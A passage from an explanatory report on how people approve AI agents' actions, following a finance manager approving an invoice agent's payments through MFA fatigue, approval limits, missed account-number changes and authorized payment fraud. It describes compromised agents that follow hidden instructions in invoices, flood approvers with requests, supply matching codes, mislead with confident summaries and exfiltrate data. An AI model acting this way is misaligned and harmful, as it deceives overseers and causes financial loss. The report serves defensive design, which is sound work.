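A token that signs exactly what its screen shows comes closest to the original requirement, but only for actions that fit on that screen. It suits the 4,800-euro invoice because the manager needs to see little more than an amount and an account number. She should compare that number with last quarter's invoice, not with the web page that sent her the request, because a falsified page could show the fraudster's number too. A token is much less suitable when the agent requests approval to email a contract, because she has to check the recipients,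 the text and the attachment. A phone page can show all of these.

Small screens are most dangerous when they leave something out without showing that anything is missing. If an action doesn't fit on a watch or in a text message, the gateway can let the manager refuse it there but require her to open the full page before approving it.

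## Repeated requests and push-approval fatigue

An attacker who can't forge the finance manager's answer or falsify her screen can still flood her with requests until she approves one, perhaps by mistake or to stop the interruptions. Her approval is then genuine, because it comes from the right person, over a channel the agent can't reach, and covers exactly the action on her screen.

Login systems had this problem before agents did. Attackers who had someone's password but not their phone triggered push requests until that person approved one. Security staff call this MFA fatigue. MFA stands for multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.

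### The Uber breach of September 2022

On September 15, 2022, the ride-hailing company Uber announced that it was responding to a security incident. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web after malware on the contractor's personal device exposed it. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the attacker was locked out until the contractor eventually accepted one.

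From there the attacker got into several employees' accounts and gained greater access to tools including Slack. He posted a message to the whole company and apparently downloaded data from a tool Uber's finance team uses to manage invoices. Uber found no sign that he had reached customers' accounts or payment details.

The intruder offered his own explanation of why the contractor gave in. According to Vice, he said he contacted the contractor on WhatsApp, posed as Uber's IT staff and said the contractor needed to let him in. He claimed that this took an hour of pestering. Uber's statement doesn't mention WhatsApp, and the intruder may have embellished his account to boast about the break-in. Dark Reading's *Uber* combines the two versions, but only the repeated requests and the final acceptance come from the company.

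### The Cisco breach of May 2022

The WhatsApp story is plausible because attackers had combined push requests with fake support staff a few months earlier at the networking company Cisco, which reported the attack itself. Cisco Talos (2022), the company's security research group, writes that an attacker took over an employee's personal Google account. The employee's browser had been copying saved passwords to that account, including the one for Cisco.

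The attacker sent the employee many push requests. Over several days, the employee also received calls from people who claimed to work for support organizations the employee trusted. The employee eventually accepted a request. The attacker then enrolled several new devices for approving logins, so he no longer needed the employee's phone. Cisco's security team noticed when he gained administrator rights and logged in to more systems.

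Cisco Talos found that the attacker had taken one employee's online folder and login data for staff, but saw no evidence that he had reached critical systems such as product development. The new devices matter most for approvals, because if one tap is enough to add a device, a single mistake lets the attacker approve every later request himself.

### Why accepting was easier than refusing

Both attackers had the password, and every login attempt produced another prompt, so they could trigger a request whenever they liked. The prompts probably gave the recipients little information to judge the requests by. Neither company describes what its prompts showed, but *Breaking Mobile Notification-based Authentication with Concurrent Attacks Outside of Mobile Devices* (Mahdad, Jubur and Saxena, 2023) examined the prompts of five large providers. The notifications often contained little more than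 a name or logo and two buttons, and one provider's didn't name the service. Users usually had to open the notification to see details such as the location.

Refusing also took more effort than accepting, because the attacker could ask again after each refusal, while accepting ended the interruptions at once. The harm from accepting came later and fell mostly on the employer.

The phone calls, and the WhatsApp message if the intruder's account is true, gave recipients the reason to accept that the push requests lacked. Nobody had to prove their identity on that second channel, yet what was said there determined the answer sent over the secure one. Persuasion by phone still works, as Cisco (2025) showed when it disclosed that a caller had deceived one of its representatives that July and exported basic profile information from a customer database.

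A compromised agent can justify repeated approval requests in the chat where the manager already expects it to explain itself, so it doesn't need a second channel. It can write "the bank rejected the first attempt, please approve again" and send the next request a second later.

### How often people accept

*Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that about 1 percent of users accept a simple, unexpected approval request on the first try. Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, takes the figure from company studies that he doesn't describe.

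Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* covers a larger set of real attacks, 15,000 from Cisco's login service Duo between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5 percent of these attacks. Most of those who accepted had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50.

Most of these people therefore approved a request before repeated requests had worn them down. The request probably seemed normal to many of them, since attacks in the United States peaked between 8 and 9 in the morning, when employees log in. But attackers usually sent only a few requests before apparently moving on to someone else, so the data don't show how many people would keep refusing if they received fifty.

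A 5 percent success rate is enough for an attacker with a long list of stolen passwords. Accepted push requests were the underlying cause of one in four incidents that Cisco Talos's response team handled in the first quarter of 2024.

People accept a login request far more often when they are already expecting one. In *Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications* (Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021), 20 participants each logged in 32 times. In half the logins, two requests from an attacker arrived along with the genuine one. Participants accepted an attacker's request in 68 percent of those logins when it showed the wrong location and network address, and in 99 percent when the details matched their own.

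Nearly all participants noticed the extra requests, but only about a fifth suspected malicious activity. Most of the others had no explanation or thought the system had sent duplicates. The participants had instructions to check the details, but they were using test accounts and had nothing to lose.

The researchers calculate that repeating the attack would raise its success rate from 68 percent to about 90 percent with two attempts and 97 percent with three. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But 4 of the 20 participants never accepted a request with the wrong details and 9 always did, so a second attempt on the same person probably adds less than they calculated.

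An agent's requests resemble the laboratory situation more than the unexpected login. A login request is itself a warning if the manager isn't logging in. But she expects requests from an agent she has given work to, and they often arrive while she is busy with something else. The agent can also time its requests for when she expects them, while a login attacker has to guess. Her chance of accepting a false request is probably well above 1 percent, although none of these studies measured it for agents.

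### What number matching changed

Number matching makes the user type a number from the login page into her phone. If she hasn't started a login, she doesn't have a number to type. An attacker who starts a login sees the number on his own screen, but he has to get it to her and persuade her to enter it. Accidental approvals also become rare, because a random guess at a two-digit number is right about one time in a hundred.

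Weinert writes that number matching and prompts that name the app and approximate location "eliminated" fatigue attacks in Microsoft's studies with customers. He gives no figures and reports the two measures together, so it isn't clear how much number matching achieved alone. Number matching offers less protection against an attacker who is already talking to the user. The Uber intruder could have sent the contractor the number to enter, if he really spent an hour messaging him.

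Typing the number is also much safer than comparing two codes by eye. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2024) asked 65 participants to compare a code on the phone with one on the login page and then tap. Participants approved about half of the fraudulent logins, and six-character codes worked no better than four-character ones.

### When the agent supplies the number

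Number matching works for logins because the attacker has trouble showing the user the right number. An agent can do this easily, because the number for a payment request has to appear somewhere, and the obvious place is the chat where the manager gave the agent the task. A compromised agent can then include the right number with every false request.

The number still keeps the manager from approving a request by accidentally touching the screen. But it no longer distinguishes requests she started from requests she didn't. An agent working overnight on a server may also have no screen to show the number on. If it sends the number by Slack or email, she is again acting on a message from a channel that may not prove who wrote it.

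An experiment by Mahdad and colleagues suggests that number matching can backfire in this situation. Twenty graduate students logged in to one service while their phones sometimes showed a request from a different service. The numbers matched, as they would if an attacker controlled the page that displayed them.

| What the student had to do | False requests approved |
|---|---|
| Tap approve | 57 percent |
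| Compare a number, then tap | 92 percent |
| Pick the matching number from several | About 98 percent |

The researchers think the extra task distracted students from the changed name and logo. Each figure is based on only 60 requests, and the students logged in 30 times in quick succession, which may have made them careless. The study didn't test typing the number. Typing would keep a stray tap from approving a request, but it could also distract people from the other details.

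It would probably help more if the manager had to type a detail specific to the action. For the 4,800-euro invoice, the gateway could ask for the last four digits of the supplier's account number from last quarter's invoice. If the agent requests payment to a different account, her digits won't match and the gateway will block the payment, even if she is approving it only to stop the prompts. This fails if she copies the digits from the agent's message, and it works only for actions with a detail she can look up elsewhere.

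### Twenty requests in one turn

In the Duo data, most requests within a login attack came within 60 seconds of each other, and each expired after 60 seconds. An agent can send requests much faster. Kodathala and colleagues checked whether agent runtimes limit the number of pending approvals, and none of the seven they could measure did so within a single run. In five of them, a single model turn raised 20 pending approvals. Microsoft's toolkit allowed 50 and leaves limits to the company that installs it.

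Twenty pending approvals aren't necessarily an attack, since an agent that has read twenty invoices may need twenty answers. The researchers didn't show these requests to anyone. They established that the runtimes do nothing by default to slow a compromised agent, but a developer can add limits.

An agent can also vary its requests, whereas someone trying to log in as the manager can only ask her to approve a login. If she refuses a payment of 4,800 euros, the agent can ask for 4,799, choose another payee or give a new explanation.

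### What limits can do

ASU, the reference design from the same study, combines five limits. Each has a gap, so they work better together than separately.

| Limit | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| One pending request per session | A pile of prompts that the manager clears without reading | Requests sent one after another |
| Merging of identical retries | The same request appearing many times | A request that differs by one cent |
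| Six calls per minute per session | Sudden bursts | Up to 360 calls in an hour |
| Three pending requests per user | Many sessions that each send a request at once | Sessions that wait their turn |
| Lockout after three refusals | Asking indefinitely | The chances before the lockout |

To test the limits, the researchers let an agent send up to 30 different harmful requests in one session to the simulated approver that reads only the prominent fields. The agent got at least one request approved in every trial without limits, and in 45 to 60 percent of trials with them, depending on the settings. With one-time codes, it succeeded slightly more often, in 65 and 70 percent of trials.

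These figures are imprecise because each setting had only 20 runs. For the default settings, the 95 percent confidence interval is 39 to 78 percent. The attack also stayed within one session, so it didn't test the limit on requests per user.

A simple calculation shows why limits reduce the risk without removing it. If the manager wrongly approves each false request with probability p, the chance that she approves at least one of n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A lockout after three refusals gives the attacker three chances instead of thirty:

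| Chance of approving each false request | At least one approval in 3 requests | At least one approval in 30 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 3 percent | 26 percent |
| 5 percent | 14 percent | 79 percent |
| 20 percent | 49 percent | 99.9 percent |

The last row is close to the simulated results. The researchers set one of this approver's error rates at 20 percent, so their results may largely reflect assumptions like that one. The formula also treats every request as equally likely to succeed, but a real manager may tire after ten requests, or become suspicious and call the IT department.

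Limits on repeated requests help most when the approver is already careful. If the approver wrongly accepts 1 percent of requests, a lockout makes a successful flood rare. At 20 percent, the attacker still succeeds about half the time despite the lockout, and the company would gain more from a better display or fewer requests.

### What a lockout costs

A lockout can interrupt legitimate work. In a 2021 study, Jubur and colleagues considered blocking repeated login attempts but warned that this would make logging in considerably harder. Users often try again because they forgot a password, lost their connection or never received the notification, and some share an account with someone who logs in at the same time.

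People also leave many ordinary requests unfinished. *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of 2,559 Duo users at the University of California, Irvine, found that 4.35 percent of authentications failed because the user didn't complete the Duo step. If these failures were independent, the chance of three in a row would be about 1 in 12,000. Such runs are probably more common, since a dead phone or a long meeting can cause several failures.

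The company therefore has to decide whether an ignored request counts toward a lockout. In the Duo data, attackers' requests failed most often because nobody responded. A lockout that counts only refusals would miss many such attacks, but one that also counts ignored requests could stop the invoice agent whenever the manager is away. A reasonable compromise would be to slow the agent down after several ignored requests and lock it out only after refusals.

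Refusals are also a normal part of working with an agent. The manager may refuse a payment because the date is wrong, refuse it again because the reference is missing, and approve the third version. If she refused the third version too, a three-refusal limit would lock out an agent that was only following her instructions. The gateway could let her choose between "refuse and correct" and "refuse as suspicious", and count only the second toward that limit. Corrections would still need their own, higher limit, because a compromised agent would get extra chances whenever she mistook an attack for an error.

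An attacker can also cause a lockout. A hidden instruction in an invoice could make the agent send three absurd requests on the morning payroll is due, and the manager's correct refusals would then trigger the lockout and block the salary payments. To limit the damage, the gateway can lock only the session that sent the requests, and the company can keep a way to pay salaries without the agent.

After a lockout, the company has to remove whatever caused the requests. For logins, Weinert recommends changing the password, because repeated requests mean the attacker has it, and a new one stops him from sending more. If an agent has read a malicious invoice, the invoice's instruction may still be in its context, and the requests can start again if the manager lifts the lockout and lets the same session continue. She should instead start a new session without the suspect invoice, and do so through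 the gateway, where the agent can't lift the lockout itself.

The gateway can also make refusing as easy as accepting. A button labeled "refuse and pause this agent" would stop the requests with one tap. The Uber contractor and the Cisco employee could not stop the requests they received by refusing them.

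## Whether people notice a wrong request

The finance manager can also approve a wrong payment when she has only one request to review and her screen accurately shows the details of the tool call, including the fraudster's account number. Experiments with bank customers and software testers suggest that people often fail to notice wrong details like this.

### One digit in eight

Banks have long relied on customers to make this kind of check. When a customer enters a transfer on her computer, the bank sends the payee's account number, the amount and a code to her phone. Before she types in the code, she should compare the account number with the one she meant to pay, in case malware has changed it.

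*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people make the comparison. The researchers asked 92 people, mostly students, to make ten transfers each on a mock banking site, with emails standing in for the text messages. The participants knew the study was about security. In two of the ten transfers, the researchers changed the account number, first in one of its eight digits and later in five. This description of the method comes from *Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung* (Haupert, 2019), a German dissertation on mobile banking.

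Sixty-one percent of participants missed the single-digit change, and 21 percent missed the larger one. Some people dropped out, so the first figure covers 75 people and the second covers 53. Those who stayed may have been more conscientious, and anyone who noticed the first change had reason to watch for another.

The larger change is more realistic because, as Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016) point out in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, a thief would need luck or cunning to get an account number one digit away from the real one. But participants did worse in later experiments with larger changes than in the first experiment. Haupert summarizes a 2016 laboratory study by Hartl and Schmuntzsch, in which 25 people confirmed transfers by text message or card reader. When the researchers secretly changed the payee and the amount, participants missed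 the change in 71 percent of cases. Half didn't check the account number, and 39 percent didn't check the amount.

### Two screens with the same false number

Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, ran the largest of these laboratory studies, with 100 employees of an IT company who all banked online. Each participant worked alone and paid two invoices on a mock site, believing the study was about how easy the confirmation methods were to use. For the second invoice, they used the same method as with their own bank, which was a text message, a card reader or an app. Software on the computer replaced the payee's account number with one that differed in 16 of its 22 characters, and 82 participants confirmed the payment without noticing.

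In the attack, the web page that asked for the code also listed the payment details, including the fraudster's account number. The phone or card reader showed the same number, so the two screens matched. Participants could have caught the substitution only by checking the number against the invoice. Many checked it against the web page instead, and a majority didn't check at all.

Real customers would have had trouble recognizing the trick, because they could hardly know whether a confirmation page with payment details was normal. Haupert and Gabert found that one German savings bank listed the details on that page for customers who used text messages or an app, but not for those who used a card reader.

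An agent can create the same false match without malware if it gives the fraudster's account number in the chat before the gateway shows that number on the finance manager's phone.

Participants with a technical background were less likely to fall for the attack, so ordinary bank customers might do even worse than this group. On the other hand, nobody in the study stood to lose money.

AlZomai and two of his co-authors later argued in *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) that checking one payment is bearable, but checking every payment is tedious and leads to apathy. They proposed that the customer photograph the bank's page with her phone, which would read the text and compare it with the bank's message for her. In a trial, 49 of 60 photographs produced usable text. However, the phone would have reported a match in Haupert and Gabert's attack,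 because the page and the message contained the same false number.

A gateway that marks new accounts on the trusted display would catch the change, because it checks all 22 characters of every account number against the company's past payments.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Comparing account numbers is dull work, and professionals might be better at recognizing a plainly dangerous action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used the coding agent in an environment created only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the command had no effect.

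The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's classifier, a model that judges each tool call, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Using the testers as a second check behind the classifier would have stopped only 6 more commands, and 110 would still have got through.

Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. Fatigue can't explain why testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands even early in a session.

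People would probably be more careful with their own code. The testers had no files to lose, and some may have assumed nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But even if people working on their own projects caught three times as many commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

The comparison with the classifier needs more caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made the classifier the default. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

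### Prompts and plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The figure alone doesn't prove that, because a careful person would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were fine. But we would expect a figure like this if ordinary users behaved like the testers.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task, so they are willing to refuse some things. But plans come at a natural pause and concern what the user wants, while permission prompts interrupt the work and concern technical steps. A plan also gives people more to disagree with, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. The higher rejection rate for plans therefore doesn't show that the same people would catch dangerous commands more often if they read prompts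 as carefully as plans.

Approving a plan also cannot replace approving the actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate description of what it would do. A plan to "pay this week's invoices" contains no account numbers, and the agent can depart from it at any step.

### Accurate prompts that explain too little

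The prompts are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that misused their access to files or could have. The researchers counted the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 of them. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 of those reports, and the prompt told them too little in 31, with a few reports involving both.

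A prompt can be accurate and still tell the user too little. One report described a request to run a Python file called "setup.py". Approving this routine-looking request allows whatever code the file contains to run. An ordinary command to build a program can likewise run a script hidden in one of the program's components, and that script can read the user's secret keys.

These are counts of complaints, mostly from GitHub, where programmers report software faults. They can't show how often approvals fail, because people have little reason to report a prompt that prevented a loss. An AI agent also did much of the labeling, although the researchers first labeled 100 reports by hand and then reviewed the agent's work. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, because people who face hundreds of prompts they can't interpret eventually switch the prompts off. This seems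 likely, but the counts don't establish it.

### Stating the consequence

Sometimes even the full details of a tool call don't reveal the harm, because the harm depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the finance manager's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the request looks fine because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

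The researchers tested four approval screens with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. The fourth screen showed the same facts as the third but combined them into a statement of the consequence. In the example, the statement was that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The screen didn't label the request a violation, so the volunteer still had to judge it.

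| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0 percent | 91.7 percent | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3 percent | 90.0 percent | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5 percent | 87.5 percent | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2 percent | 85.8 percent | 33 seconds |

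Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and volunteers, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the statement lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Their 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so there may have been no benefit. With 20 people per screen, the study could detect only large differences. When the harm depended on a link across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen.

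Better screens also take longer to use. A manager who handles 50 requests a day would spend about 28 minutes on them with the fourth screen, compared with about 14 with the first.

The volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, but the volunteers had only to review requests, and half of those requests were harmful. An invoice agent might make one harmful request in a thousand. If the manager refused harmless requests at the same rate as the volunteers, she would reject about 140 of them for each harmful request she received. She would soon learn that her doubts were nearly always wrong, and would probably start approving requests more readily.

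### Habituation

People respond less to a signal the more often it arrives without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. *Things that Make us Stupid*, a set of lecture slides on security design, compares clicking OK to the habit of train drivers who heard a bell before each departure and came to pull away as soon as it rang. A dispute over the duties of guards and drivers delayed a fix until 1980, after an accident had killed seven people.

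Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may approve the next one before reading it, especially if the requests look alike. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell in which people tended to accept consent dialogs without thinking them through when the dialogs resembled familiar ones.

Some people deliberately don't check what they are approving. In *Exploring, Expanding and Evaluating Usable Security in Online Banking* (Kiljan, 2017), seven experts rated ways to confirm payments. One, who confirmed his own payments by text message, said he didn't check the details because the risk seemed too low to be worth his time.

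It may be reasonable for a manager not to check every payment. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and the average payment is 4,800 euros. A check that always catches fraud then saves an average of 48 cents per payment. If it takes half a minute of a manager's time at 60 euros an hour, it costs 50 cents. But if the supplier's account number has just changed, the chance of fraud might be one in a hundred, and the same check saves 48 euros on average. If a company asks for equal care with every payment, the checks will often not be worth the manager's time, and she may also skip the ones that matter.

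Warnings can keep people's attention in some settings. Alhanahnah and Chadwick cite a large study of web browsers by Akhawe and Felt, in which users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. Users stopped at most of these warnings, probably partly because they appeared only when the browser had found something suspicious. Most approval requests from an agent, by contrast, appear when nothing is wrong.

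A warning can also fail because people want to finish what they are doing. Haupert describes a 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues in which 67 people had to log in to online banking while the warnings grew more alarming. Many entered their passwords anyway.

### Whether approving wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that supervising agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare case the machine can't handle.

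A finance manager who used to enter invoices herself would have known her main suppliers' banks and usual amounts. After two years of approving an agent's work, she may have forgotten them, and could read every word of a request without finding the new account number strange.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train or evaluate agents on whether users approve of their work. If tired people tend to approve short, confident summaries, training can favor agents that write them, even if nobody intends it. Those summaries then make it even easier to approve without thinking. The researchers present this loop as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

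Their paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Much of the evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and from programmers' accounts of their own work. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within single sessions, so it can't show whether months of approving requests cause a lasting loss of skill.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as it works. People may also adapt badly, by switching off their prompts, as some did in Zhong and colleagues' reports.

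Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but they point out that a tired person still has to read the explanations. The experiment with four screens supports both points, since more information prevented many harmful approvals but roughly doubled the time each decision took.

Proposed remedies include breaks, shifts, and regular practice at the task without the agent. Another is to have the approver record her own view before she sees the agent's. For example, the manager could look up the supplier's account number before opening the request.

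A company can also plant errors. The gateway would occasionally send the manager a request with a false account number, which it would not run even if she approved it. If she did approve it, the company would know that her attention had slipped and could give her a break or hand the work to a colleague. Planted errors would also give her a reason to keep reading, because wrong requests would no longer be so rare. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge performance. With one planted request a week, it would also take months to tell a careful approver from a careless one.

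Zhong and colleagues' experimental file system is designed to ask people for approval less often. An agent can work on files without asking about each command, but the system holds the agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together. It interrupts the user only for sensitive steps that nobody can undo, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. A company could similarly hold payments until the end of the day, although a manager may approve a list of thirty payments as carelessly as thirty separate requests.

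### Whether another channel would help

None of these experiments compares channels directly by randomly assigning people to approve the same request in a chat, by text message or on a separate device. Haupert and Gabert's participants each used whichever of three methods they had with their own bank, so any difference between the groups could come from the people. Hartl and Schmuntzsch tested text messages and card readers but didn't report how many attacks targeted each.

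The closest comparison is between a silent device and a speaking one. Alhanahnah and Chadwick simulated a small device that shows the payee's account number and the amount, with buttons to accept or decline, and a second version that also reads the details aloud. In the first trial, ten students made five transfers with each version, and one account number in each set had a changed digit. Seven students missed the change with the silent version, and four missed it with the speaking one. But everyone used the silent version first, so practice may have helped them with the speaking one.

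In a second trial, on a website that pays people for small tasks, each participant used only one version. Twelve percent of those using the silent version noticed the change, compared with 33 percent of those using the speaking one.

The researchers could use only 413 of the 2,249 submissions, and they suspect that many of the remaining participants accepted everything without checking. The trials suggest that speech helps, but they can't show whether a separate device does, because both versions were windows on the participant's own screen.

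Moving an approval to a phone adds effort, but that effort goes into picking up the phone, unlocking it and opening the request, not into reading the account number. The bank customers in Haupert and Gabert's study already had the details on a second device, and most missed a number that was almost entirely different. In the earlier experiment with login requests, matching a number seemed to distract students from the name of the service.

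Extra effort helps more when it involves the detail that might be wrong. Alhanahnah and Chadwick recommended an existing German card reader over their own device. The customer types some of the payment details into the reader, which computes a code from them, and the bank rejects the payment if the code doesn't match it. A typing mistake therefore blocks a good payment, whereas a careless tap on Alhanahnah and Chadwick's device releases a bad one.

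In *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016) describe a scheme in which the customer enters the critical details on a trusted device from the start, and the bank acts on those details. She doesn't have to compare anything, so the payment's safety doesn't depend on her noticing a difference.

With an invoice agent, the manager would have to type the supplier's whole account number, not only the last four digits as suggested earlier for repeated requests. She would be doing part of the agent's job, which is reasonable when an account number is new but not for thirty routine payments a morning.

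A separate channel might also get more attention if the company used it rarely. A request on the manager's phone would stand out if she received only two or three a month, all for unusual payments. This fits the evidence on habituation, though none of these studies tested it. If the company sent every request to her phone, she would probably learn to approve them as quickly as she did in the chat.

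## Approvals given under deception, pressure or force

The finance manager can read and understand every field of a request and still approve a payment she would refuse if she were free to choose.

A person who approves a payment may have been deceived about the reason for it. For example, the account may belong to the company named on her screen, but that company will never deliver the goods. Under pressure, she may doubt the payment or know that it is wrong, but she would lose something by refusing, perhaps her job if the order comes from her boss. Under force, someone threatens to hurt her or her family. Real cases often combine these, as in the Arup video call, where the employee faced both a false story and the apparent authority of a chief financial officer.

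If someone has deceived the person approving a payment, one more fact may be enough to make her refuse. If her boss is pressing her, she probably has the facts already and needs a way to refuse without being punished. Neither helps much if someone is pointing a gun at her, and in that case she is better protected if her approval can't release the money.

### Why a stronger signature doesn't help

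A signature the manager makes under threat passes the gateway's check like any other, because the check doesn't depend on why she signed. Requiring a face or fingerprint to unlock the phone doesn't prevent this, because a robber can hold the phone up to her face.

Since 2020, EU law has required two independent authentication factors for most electronic payments. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule doesn't apply. Payments to recipients outside the area also differ in other ways, but the gap is large. The benefit of strong authentication was "less clear" for credit transfers, in which customers send money from their own accounts.

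This is likely because criminals get the customer to authenticate. According to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025), more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024 came from criminals manipulating the payer. Customers bore about 85 percent of that year's €2.2 billion in losses, mainly because they had started the transfers themselves.

### Payments that victims authorize themselves

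Britain counts these cases separately, as authorized push payment fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, puts the 2025 losses at £576.4 million in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), 19 percent more than the year before. Losses from payments the customer didn't authorize fell by 5 percent, to £703.4 million. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), losses from authorized fraud rose by another 22 percent in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, nearly half of all payment fraud losses.

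These scams may not have become more common. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report one. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's payments regulator commissioned, counted scams by the date they happened. By that measure, the monthly value was about 21 percent lower in the year from October 2024 than in 2023. The count leaves out scams that took more than six months to surface, so it doesn't show whether investment scams fell. It also ends in September 2025, so it can't explain the rise in 2026.

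Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims up to £85,000 each, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Frontier Economics credits this rule with at least part of the fall in fraud, because fraud fell most at the firms that previously had the most. This pattern is consistent with the rule having helped, but unusually bad figures also tend to improve on their own, and there was no group of banks without the rule for comparison.

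Some of the fraud probably moved to international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses on those transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If a company delayed its agent's bank transfers but let the agent buy gift cards immediately, some fraud would probably move to gift cards.

### Checking the payee's name

UK Finance divides the scams into two kinds, and the difference matters for an invoice agent. In the first, the victim means to pay a real solicitor or supplier, but a criminal supplies a different account. These scams made up just under a quarter of losses in 2025, down from more than half in 2020. In the second, the money goes to the payee the victim chose, but that payee is the criminal. Losses from the second kind rose by 35 percent in 2025, to £437 million.

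Payee-name checks work against the redirected payments. The payer enters a name and an account number, the payee's bank compares them, and the payer sees any mismatch before sending the money. Britain's largest banks began introducing the check in 2020, and EU payment firms have had to offer it since October 9, 2025.

Redirected payments have fallen since 2020, as we would expect if the checks worked, but banks also added warnings and better monitoring in those years. According to Vixio, a news service on payment rules, the British regulator concluded early on that the checks had prevented an even larger rise in scams, but the regulator was judging its own policy. The European evidence is even more limited. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* describes a survey in which 68 percent of Latvians had noticed the check, and half of those said that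 it or a similar service had helped prevent incorrect transfers. Some of these were presumably typing mistakes rather than scams.

A name check can't detect a dishonest payee who gives the correct name. UK Finance adds that people who believe in an investment tend to go ahead regardless of any warning.

The bank's check that the payee's name matches the account can also fail if an agent copies both the name and the account number from a fraudulent invoice. The invoice may give the name on the fraudster's own account, and the bank will then report a match. The gateway should therefore take the name from the company's supplier records, provided the agent can't edit them.

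### Holding a suspicious payment

British banks can also take up to four business days to execute or refuse a transfer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, according to the FCA, the UK's financial regulator. Before the law changed at the end of October 2024, they had to do so by the end of the next business day.

The bank can use the time to talk to the customer. Firms told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often had to speak to people directly to interrupt a scam, which they called "breaking the spell". A scammer keeps his victim busy and tells her what to say to the bank, so she may not doubt him until she talks to someone else.

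Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the four-day hold. Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* lists both the delay law and payee-name checks as outside the evaluation's scope. One firm reported losses about 50 percent below its own forecast after it introduced holds for risky payments, but it also added new detection models, warnings and customer education at the same time.

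The payments industry objected that holds would hurt honest customers. In Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry*, Alex Reddish of Tribe Payments predicted that "it will be consumers who lose out the most". Frontier Economics found more friction, mostly for payments and customers that banks considered risky, but no clear sign that people used instant transfers less.

### Brazil's night limit

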